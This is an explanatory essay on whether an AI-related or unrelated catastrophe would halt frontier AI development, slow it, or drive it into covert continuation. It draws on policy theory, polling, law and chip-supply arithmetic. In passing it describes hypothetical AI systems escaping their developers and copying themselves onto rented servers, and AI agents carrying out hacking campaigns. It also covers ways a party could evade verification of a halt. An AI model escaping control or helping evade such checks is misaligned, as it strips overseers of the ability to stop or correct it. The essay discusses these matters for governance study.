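# Would a catastrophe halt AI development or drive it into secrecy?

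## The question and the terms it uses

Whether a catastrophe would halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a question in AI governance, the field that studies how states, companies and international bodies might control the technology. A disaster might lead governments and companies to announce a halt, but any of them could still continue in secret or keep what it needs to restart quickly. The question also covers wars and pandemics in which AI played no part, because these change what governments fear and what they can afford.

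Suppose a cyberattack cuts off electricity and banking in a large country for a week. Card payments fail, hospitals run short of generator fuel, and investigators find that the attackers used AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to break into the systems of grid operators and banks. Parts of this scenario have already happened on a smaller scale. The August 2026 post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* recounts that a cyberattack on three Ukrainian energy distributors in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline, fuel ran short across the region, and the attackers collected a $4.4 million ransom. Both attacks predate capable AI agents. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic partly disrupted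 a hacking campaign in which an agent running on Anthropic's own software carried out most of the operation by itself.

A catastrophe could lead to four outcomes. The first is a halt, meaning that development of more capable AI stops, whether by law, by international agreement or by the companies' own decision. Existing systems may keep running. The second is a slowdown, in which development continues under licences or longer testing and the next models arrive later than they would have. The third is that work goes on as before once the immediate disruption and the hearings are over. The fourth is a public halt with covert continuation, meaning that a developer carries on in secret after agreeing, or being ordered, to stop. These outcomes can also be mixed, since one country might halt while another only slows down.

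In the first months, a halt that someone is breaking looks much the same from outside as one that everyone is keeping, because no new models appear in either case. Much of the literature therefore concerns verification, which is how one party can gain justified confidence that another is keeping agreed rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the tools for this, most of which work by exposing a breach.

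### Three kinds of disaster

An AI system can cause a disaster itself, people can cause one with the help of AI, or the disaster can have nothing to do with AI. The first kind is usually called loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that escapes its creators and gathers resources on its own to copy itself and gain power. The second kind is called misuse, and includes disasters where people get a model's help with a biological weapon. The blackout above is also misuse, since human attackers chose the targets. COVID-19, with between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, is an example of a disaster unrelated to AI.

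A war may or may not count as an AI catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists conflict between great powers over AI among the technology's main dangers. AI would be the reason for such a war even if no AI system did any of the damage.

Real events can be hard to classify. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* reported the following month that nobody had yet confirmed AI's role. A pathogen designed with AI might carry no trace of AI use, and the public would then mistake misuse for a natural outbreak. At least at first, the politics of a halt depend more on what people believe caused the event than on its actual cause.

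### How large a catastrophe is

A catastrophe here means an event that causes mass casualties or economic damage on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, but leaves governments working. The definition excludes events that destroy governments because someone has to be able to order a halt and enforce it. As a minimum, Zhang and colleagues suggest dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

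*California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most powerful AI models, draws a similar line. It concerns the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count. On a plain reading, the week-long blackout might fall outside the definition if the hackers directed their agents closely, however many people died.

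China has no single numerical threshold for a catastrophe. Its national emergency plan of February 2025, published by Xinhua as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four tiers by harm and reach, but leaves the State Council and the ministries to set the thresholds. The plan also lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the things officials must monitor. For workplace accidents, the *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* put the top tier at more than 30 deaths, more than 100 serious injuries or direct losses above 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

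A Chinese grading guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, sets a separate scale for cyber incidents. An incident is in the top tier if critical infrastructure is down completely for six hours, or if it affects the water, power, heating or transport of more than 10 million people. The imagined blackout would pass the six-hour threshold on its first day. The guide appears to be a draft, and its numbers may differ from those in the final reporting rules, which took effect on 1 November 2025 according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025).

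Thresholds like these determine who must report an incident, which officials take charge and what companies must plan for. They are a poor guide to whether anyone will want to halt AI development. The crash of one full airliner exceeds California's threshold for deaths, but airlines keep flying after such crashes.

### What "warning shot" means

The phrase "warning shot" comes from the practice of firing a shot meant to miss, so that the other side knows the next one may hit. In writing on AI, it means a harmful event caused by AI, short of human extinction, that could change how seriously people take the risk. The harms AI has done so far are small compared with those some researchers predict, and many people are waiting for evidence connecting the two, which a warning shot might provide. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* treats a warning shot as successful only if effective action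 follows, and sets out eight criteria for success, including that people blame AI for the harm.

Some writers use the phrase more loosely, for near misses or alarming demonstrations in which nobody is hurt. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used an older expression, "fire alarm", for much the same thing.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects to the notion of a warning shot, calling it "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved erratically in 2023, some observers saw a warning and others saw a minor bug that was easy to fix. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 also divided opinion. According to the essay *Warning shots*, the American rear admiral Rawson Bennett dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", while much of the public wondered whether satellites with nuclear warheads would be next.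 The public's view prevailed and a space race followed, which shows that people can agree they have had a warning and still respond by building faster.

### What AI development consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer needs specialised chips, a lot of electricity to run and cool them, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns), training data, and researchers who can combine them. Chips are the easiest of these for outsiders to count. Scher and Thiergart point out that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, whereas a person can memorise an algorithm and take it elsewhere. A disaster might also remove some of these inputs directly, for instance by stopping chip factories, whatever governments decided.

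Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run AI, measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power relative to one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that practical rate, 30,000 H100s would need about 10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8 million seconds, or a little over three months, to perform 10^26 operations.

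Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of fragments. Thousands of chips share the work and have to exchange their corrections constantly, which favours a few large data centres with very fast internal connections.

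Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. A modest group of chips can hold one copy of the model and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside world. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not usefully join a larger training run. The distinction between training and inference has become less clear, because developers also improve models by having them attempt tasks and then adjusting the weights according to the results, a method called reinforcement learning. A good deal of training therefore now consists of running the model, and California's threshold of 10^26 operations includes that computing.

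A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the original data, the researchers or the months of training. Some companies publish their weights for download, and no later law can recall every copy. A halt could therefore stop people from making better models far more easily than it could remove existing ones.

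At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including these three as well as Meta and Microsoft. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind and publish the weights of many of their models. An effective halt would therefore require at least two governments and perhaps a dozen companies to take part, a small number for most industries.

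### Secret progress and capability in reserve

Covert continuation means advancing AI development in secret. For example, a ministry might sign an agreement and then train a stronger model at an undeclared site, meaning a data centre or laboratory that it has not reported to the inspectors. A reserve capability only preserves the option to use forbidden or unreleased AI, or to restart development, at short notice. Its owner holds back models, chips or staff for this purpose. A company that stops training but keeps its model weights, chips and research team has a reserve, and it may have broken no rule.

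Companies keep models out of public view in ordinary times too. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public does not see these summaries.

Inspectors would have to look for different things to detect covert continuation and a reserve. Covert continuation requires electricity, working chips and people doing restricted research, meaning research that an agreement would forbid because it makes AI more capable or undermines verification. Chip-use verification, in which inspectors check what known chips are doing, not where they are, might detect it at a declared site, which is one that its owner has reported. A stored copy of the weights uses no power and needs no staff. But if a reserve has staff who keep the dormant model in working order,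 it can gradually turn into covert continuation as they begin to improve the model.

### The main positions

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, want governments to build an "Off Switch" now, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI on demand. They want governments eventually to use it for a worldwide halt to the development and deployment of frontier systems. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* favours an immediate halt, and considers it quite plausible that no disaster short of extinction will produce an adequate response. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes a more patient view, that much stronger measures may become right one day but should wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, proposes in its *Q&A* (2026) that somebody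 systematically track the early signs of lost control and report them to policymakers before it is too late.

Others expect or prefer rivalry. In one scenario, a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI first and then controls its development everywhere. Barnett and Scher trace this scenario in part to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and they reject it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a standoff in which states hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

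Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements on AI development, even at short notice, if they had strong political will and access to one another's data centres. They also expect anyone who broke a ban on large training runs to do so in secret, probably by spreading the work over many small sites.

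## How a disaster leads governments to stop a technology, or not

For a disaster to lead to a ban on AI training, people must notice the harm and blame AI for it. They must then decide that development should stop, though they could as easily decide that they need better AI to protect themselves. Finally, someone with the legal power to order a halt must have a workable plan for one.

### Focusing events and policy windows

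The political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy to develop a widely used account of how disasters change policy. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes three mostly independent "streams": problems competing for officials' attention, proposals that experts and lobbyists have already worked out, and politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want and what mood the public seems to be in. A new law becomes possible when somebody joins a problem to a proposal while the politics are favourable, a moment known as a policy window. A worsening statistic can open the window, and so can a "focusing event", such as a disaster that pushes a problem to the top of the agenda.

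Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, made the idea easier to test. By his definition, as set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. It is called "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland studied natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of them changed which issues dominated their field, and interest groups often tried to widen the issue or contain it.

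Attention to a disaster does not reliably produce laws. The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. School shootings also draw lawmakers' attention but seldom change policy much. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, attributes this partly to the limits on what Congress can do. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for prevention programmes. Congress cannot easily restrict entertainment and does not run schools, so it settled on harsher penalties and funding for school security. After an AI disaster, legislators might likewise pass whatever is easiest, such as longer sentences for hackers.

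DeLeo and colleagues counted eleven federal laws on COVID-19 between March and the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. All of them dealt with the pandemic's immediate effects, and none tried to prevent a similar crisis. The study covers only the first months, when Congress was barely meeting in person, so it could not include later reforms. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it arrived gradually, struck everywhere and was known to health officials before the public, but *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats it as a prime example of one, though surrounded by misinformation and political polarisation.

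The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how much a government's reaction to a disaster depends on which proposals are ready. Congress quickly passed the USA Patriot Act, which widened police and intelligence powers. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later and reported after Congress had already made its main changes. Birkland concludes that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves.

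Opponents of change also know that a policy window closes quickly, so they can delay until the alarm fades and people notice what a new policy would cost. They often start with what Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. AI companies may have something close to this, since they employ many of the people who can explain to a legislator what went wrong.

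### Eight criteria for a warning shot

Writers aligned with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied similar reasoning to AI in the August 2026 post on warning shots mentioned earlier. In their view an event must meet eight criteria to produce an effective response:

1. Likelihood: the event could plausibly happen, given what is known now.
2. Timeliness: it happens while there is still time to prevent something worse.
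3. Viscerality: people notice it and it makes a strong impression.
4. Suddenness: the harm comes quickly enough for society to experience it as a single moment, before people can get used to it.
5. Unexpectedness: it surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believe.
6. Attribution: people think AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. Backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development and does not leave them wanting more of it.
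8. Response availability: a well-developed policy already exists, well-placed people support it, and easier measures have visibly failed.

The case studies apply seven of the eight criteria to pandemics, several military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure. They omit the eighth because it depends little on the type of disaster.

### A pandemic made with AI

Suppose a small group follows a model's advice to make a virus more contagious, and the virus kills several million people. The writers think such an event is plausible, because current models already increase the number of people who could attempt this work and the safeguards are imperfect. A pandemic would also be visceral and unexpected. They count it as sudden too, although it would not be sudden by Birkland's stricter standard. Timing is more doubtful, since a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments for months while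 AI development continued at nearly the same pace.

The main difficulty is attributing a disaster to AI. Scientists have not settled how COVID-19 began, or where the 1918 influenza did. Proof that a virus came from a laboratory would not show that AI had helped to make it. The best evidence might be the attackers' conversations with a chatbot, but the chatbot's company may have deleted them. Some companies keep conversations only if their software has flagged them as dangerous, and a filter too weak to stop the attackers might also have failed to flag their conversations. The company would also have a motive to hide any evidence it found. Competent attackers could spread their questions over several accounts and models, or download a model and run it on their own computers, where no company would have a record.

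An organisation that knows whether AI played a part in a disaster may keep that secret. After an American strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 160 people, the US military refused to say whether it had used AI to plan the attack, according to Futurism's *Blast Radius*.

Even if investigators traced a pandemic to AI, a backlash might not follow. Doctors would probably be using AI in the emergency response, and governments would want it to screen orders for synthetic DNA. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines AI companies arguing that the danger lay in the wrong people having AI and that the world needed a better model to defend against pandemics. If the attackers had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed.

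### An attack on power or payments

Investigators would find it much easier to link AI to the week-long blackout imagined at the start. In 2025 and 2026, attackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies, and their rapid code changes were a clear sign of automation. Anthropic itself reported the 2025 campaign that ran on its software.

A blackout would have to disrupt daily life for a long time to make a lasting impression. The pipeline shutdown of 2021 caused panic buying and queues at American petrol stations, although the attackers never reached the pipeline's control systems. The attack on Ukraine's grid was more technically sophisticated, but the outage was short and few people outside the security field remember it. Attacks may also worsen so gradually that the public gets used to them, especially since experts have warned about them for years.

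Blame can also fall on several companies at once. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a recent hacking campaign against South Korean financial organisations, including reported breaches at two banks. A hacker from China allegedly used tools built on Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. A government that wanted to punish the responsible developer would have had to choose between companies in two countries.

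The blackout is more likely to fail on the seventh criterion, backlash. When Anthropic reported the 2025 campaign, it justified continuing to release models that attackers could misuse in this way by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for cyber defence. According to Curi, most cybersecurity professionals take a similar view of models that anyone can download, and see other AI systems as the only remedy. On this reasoning, a successful attack is a reason to buy more AI. If a hostile state was behind the attack, the public might also direct its anger at that state and largely overlook the technology. The MIRI-aligned writers accept, however, that if serious disruption continued, people might conclude that AI defences could not keep up with AI attacks.

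They find the same weakness in military AI. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting its casualties by up to 30%, and a public that sees robots replace soldiers will probably ask for more robots.

### Whether all eight are necessary

An event that must meet all eight criteria is likely to fall short. If it had an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting them all would be 0.8^8, or about 17%. In practice the criteria would be correlated, since a blackout that killed thousands of people would also be more visceral, more surprising and more likely to cause a backlash. There could also be several disasters, and if five independent events each had a 17% chance, the chance that at least one would meet all the criteria would be about 60%. These numbers are only an illustration, and the source of the criteria contains no probabilities.

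Some of the criteria also seem unnecessary. COVID-19 dominated Congress even though it wasn't sudden in Birkland's sense. Research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, which open instead as experience of a problem accumulates. Kingdon likewise observed that people may dismiss one event as a fluke but see a trend when a second soon follows. A series of moderate AI incidents might therefore achieve what the writers expect only from a single shock, and they acknowledge that effective policy could come in many steps. Surprise can even hinder reform, because officials can blame an unforeseeable disaster on chance.

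Timeliness and backlash matter so much to the writers because they believe that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all humans, everyone will die. To them, an effective response means restraints strong enough to prevent that. They would probably not consider strict licensing and a two-year delay after a disaster effective. Someone who thought the danger smaller, or easier to manage with ordinary regulation, could reasonably call the same result a success.

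The paper leaves AI systems that escape human control, mass unemployment and war over AI for future work. An escaped AI would be harder for the industry to explain away, because the developer's own product would have done the damage and there would be no terrorist or foreign government to blame. The cases the paper does examine support its conclusion that an adequate response may never come, but they do not show that this is the likely outcome, particularly as they omit the one criterion that people can prepare for in advance.

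### Preparing for the day after

Campaigners for a pause often reply that the effect of a disaster depends on the work people do beforehand. If the public already understands roughly how AI could cause a catastrophe, it is more likely to recognise one, and legislators with a draft bill can act before attention moves on. *Will there be warning shots?* cites the American invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Iraq's government was largely unrelated to the attacks, but some US officials already wanted to overthrow it and used the attacks as an opportunity. The argument is that politicians who were ready could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. The example is also a reason to worry that the response won't be sensible, because a plan can be ready and popular without addressing what went wrong.

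Governments do not seem well prepared for an AI crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. A government would need to know who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order the cloud company to shut the servers down. The paper lists 65 capabilities that a government might need and rates 13 of them against scenarios involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the concentration of power. In most cases, the researchers judged that a government could not use the capability in time without specific preparation. Existing institutions could meet some of the needs in biological and cyber emergencies but did worse on loss of control, where some scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities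 with no substitute. The results are preliminary, since the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice.

In October 2026 Curi reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through what would happen on "the day after" a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it runs preparedness exercises but does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

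The planners assumed that Democrats would gain ground in the November midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down. They also expected Congress to struggle, because many members know little about AI and a slowdown could hurt an economy that now depends heavily on building data centres. Capable models that anyone can already download are another obstacle.

Much of the companies' effort goes into educating members of Congress. According to Curi, executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster. In Kingdon's terms, they are adding proposals to the policy stream before the window opens. Some of these proposals may be good, but a campaign for a halt would have to compete with the companies, which have more money, more technical staff and an existing relationship with legislators.

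### Public opinion before a disaster

Many Americans already want AI to develop more slowly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

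Other polls with different questions have had similar results. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 35% of Americans consider AI's effect on society negative and 10% positive, while most call it mixed. In Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

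Americans have become more concerned about AI without a catastrophe. Pew Research Center has asked them since 2021 whether they feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was again 52% in June 2026. Since most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, a disaster would have to make the issue urgent enough to change how they vote. That effect is harder to predict from a poll.

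Voters don't clearly trust either party more on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Slightly fewer than half of adults consider competition with China a highly important goal for AI policy, while about eight in ten say the same of keeping AI under human control. Trump's argument could still become more persuasive after a disaster, especially if China had caused it.

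### Who could order a stop today

The European Commission has the clearest powers, but they cover the sale of models more than their development. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could keep a dangerous model out of Europe while its developer trained a stronger one in California. The Commission should at least learn of a disaster quickly, because the EU's voluntary code for these models gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, as Zhang and colleagues note.

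The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI and no general power to halt its development. The White House relies on a voluntary arrangement that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models (Axios, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, 2026). California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. These state laws mainly require transparency, so they would help officials find out about a catastrophe but would not give them a general power to stop training. A president who wanted an immediate halt would have to rely on statutes written for other emergencies, and companies could challenge the order in court.

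Two bills in Congress would change this. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. As Reason described it in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed requiring a "kill switch" for advanced AI. Curi reports that the kill switch has support in both parties and from some companies, which makes it more likely to be the proposal at hand if a disaster creates a chance to legislate. But switching off a running system does not prevent its developer from training another, and experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems.

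In China, companies must register public-facing generative AI and pass a security assessment before releasing it, so officials can block a model. Zhang and colleagues say the current rules mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk as well. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model that crosses one could face limits on further development, but companies can choose whether to adopt the framework.

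## Whether a disaster would cut off the chips, power and money AI needs

A disaster could also interrupt AI development without anyone deciding to stop it. War could close the factories that make AI chips, a grid failure could shut down data centres, a pandemic could keep engineers at home, and a financial crash could end the borrowing that pays for expansion. How much work continued would depend on what developers could do with the chips, staff and cash they already had.

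### Where the inputs come from

Of these inputs, chips come from the fewest places. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips by late 2025, and its chips provided over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Nvidia, like Google, Amazon and AMD, sends its designs to be manufactured by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. MIRI puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90%, and notes that probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips.

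TSMC also depends on other companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of an AI chip. TSMC then joins the memory and the processor in one package, a step that Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks separately because it can limit production by itself. Because the supply chain relies on so few companies, it is easy to monitor, but a single war or earthquake could stop most of the supply.

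Electricity and staff are less concentrated. By late 2025 AI data centres had a total power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Most of them are in the United States, where Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up, compared with about 10% in China. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, by MIRI's estimate, and probably hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. A MIRI researcher guesses that without the top 500 people, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the current rate.

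### A war over Taiwan

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would stop most of the supply of new AI chips. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021) that replacing Taiwan's contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. This estimate covers all kinds of chips and predates the AI boom. TSMC has since invested heavily in plants in Arizona and is building others in Japan and Germany. These should shorten the interruption in AI chip supply if they can also get memory and packaging. Two of the three memory makers are South Korean, so a war that spread to the rest of the region could interrupt the memory supply too.

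China would still produce some AI chips. Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under American export controls, uses a separate manufacturing chain and supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. But China would start from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

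Existing data centres outside Taiwan would keep running. Their capacity might even grow for a few months after the last chip shipment, because chips take time to install.

### How far the existing chips would go

If no new AI chips arrived anywhere after the end of 2026, AI development would depend on the existing stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). Multiplying the two gives a current stock of roughly 40 million.

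This stock would shrink as chips failed, but MIRI is not aware of any good estimates of how long chips take to burn out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, because new purchases far outweigh them. If purchases stopped, this method would overstate the remaining stock.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides some of the best evidence on how often AI chips fail. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, 220 of them caused by a faulty chip or its memory. That is 1.3% of the chips, or about 9% a year. Technicians can return some faulty chips to service, so the rate of permanent loss may be lower, although it could rise as the chips age.

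If 9% of chips were lost each year, a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents would fall to about 36 million after one year and 30 million after three. If capacity grew 2.6 times in the past year, about 60% of it is less than a year old, and those chips would keep working until 2029 even if they lasted only three years. Owners would have a strong reason to repair old chips that they would normally replace.

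The larger effect would be the loss of growth. If the stock of chips had kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would have passed 100 million H100-equivalents after one year and 270 million after two. Developers would instead have about a third of the expected computing power after the first year and an eighth after the second.

They could still train large models. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. At the practical speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each H100, a million H100-equivalents could repeat that run in about two weeks:

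5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.25 million seconds

Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind alone had the use of 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With a million H100-equivalents, a run five times the size of Grok 4's would take about ten weeks, and one 25 times the size would take a year. A company in DeepMind's position could therefore keep up the recent trend for perhaps two more fivefold increases before its runs became impractically long. It might manage fewer, since developers rarely disclose the size of their runs and some have probably exceeded Grok 4's already.

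These calculations also assume that the company used all its chips for one training run, but it would want to keep some for researchers' experiments and for customers using existing models. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for running models is already growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. In a shortage, each chip used for training would cost its owner more in lost sales, so training could slow down more than the number of chips alone would explain.

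Researchers would still look for better algorithms, which can make up for some of the missing hardware. MIRI cites early research that found about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. But many ideas that work in a small model still have to be tested in a large one, and those tests would compete with other work for the same chips.

A chip embargo lasting a few years would considerably slow frontier AI development but not end it. The slowdown would be gradual because developers would start with more chips than they had ever had.

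### A long grid failure

A data centre without electricity stops when its backup runs out. Diesel generators can usually power a site for a day or more, and longer if fuel deliveries continue, but in a regional emergency hospitals and water companies would probably get the fuel first. Little work would be lost, because training software regularly saves a copy of the weights. Engineers can resume from the last copy when the power returns, or move it to a site elsewhere. The week-long blackout imagined at the start would delay work at the affected sites by about a week.

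The insurance market Lloyd's estimated in *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid* (2013) that a storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859, the most intense on record, could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years. The length would depend largely on how many spare transformers were available, because currents induced by the storm can destroy transformers, and manufacturers build replacements to order. The risk was highest between Washington and New York. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, is at one end of that corridor.

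Even an outage of this size would leave most Americans with power. Colossus 2 and many of the other largest AI sites are far from the Atlantic coast, and some data centres generate part of their own electricity. Companies would lose capacity and customers for months, but they could continue frontier training in other states. Officials might ration electricity and cut off AI companies to keep homes heated. The government would be making that decision because power was scarce, so the cutoff would probably end with the shortage.

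Only a power failure across most of the United States would stop more than half of the world's AI computing at once. If the outage lasted for months, it would also threaten food, water and the government's ability to function.

### A severe pandemic

Some advocates of a halt worry that a severe pandemic would occupy governments for months while AI developers carried on at nearly their usual pace. By the time officials returned to AI, the systems might be too powerful to control. A pandemic could therefore make a halt less likely, even if AI had helped to cause it.

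The COVID-19 pandemic fits the first part of the argument fairly well. OpenAI published GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, in May 2020, when much of the world was under lockdown. Revenue at the chipmaker TSMC rose by about a quarter that year, as people working from home bought more electronics. Programmers can work remotely, and a data centre needs few people on site.

AI agents have since made developers less dependent on having every engineer available. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured by what it would cost at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. An agent can continue routine work while a leading researcher is ill, though it cannot yet replace the researcher.

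However, COVID-19 is weak evidence about a much deadlier disease. A pandemic that killed 5% of adults would kill about 25 of the 500 most important researchers if they were no better protected than anyone else, and the survivors could probably continue. The greater danger to AI development would be workers refusing to enter power stations, ports and chip factories. TSMC's engineers cannot run a plant from home, and a delay at any of its specialised suppliers can hold up production. If workers stayed away, new chips would stop arriving, much as they would in a war over Taiwan, but existing chips would keep running as long as the grid did.

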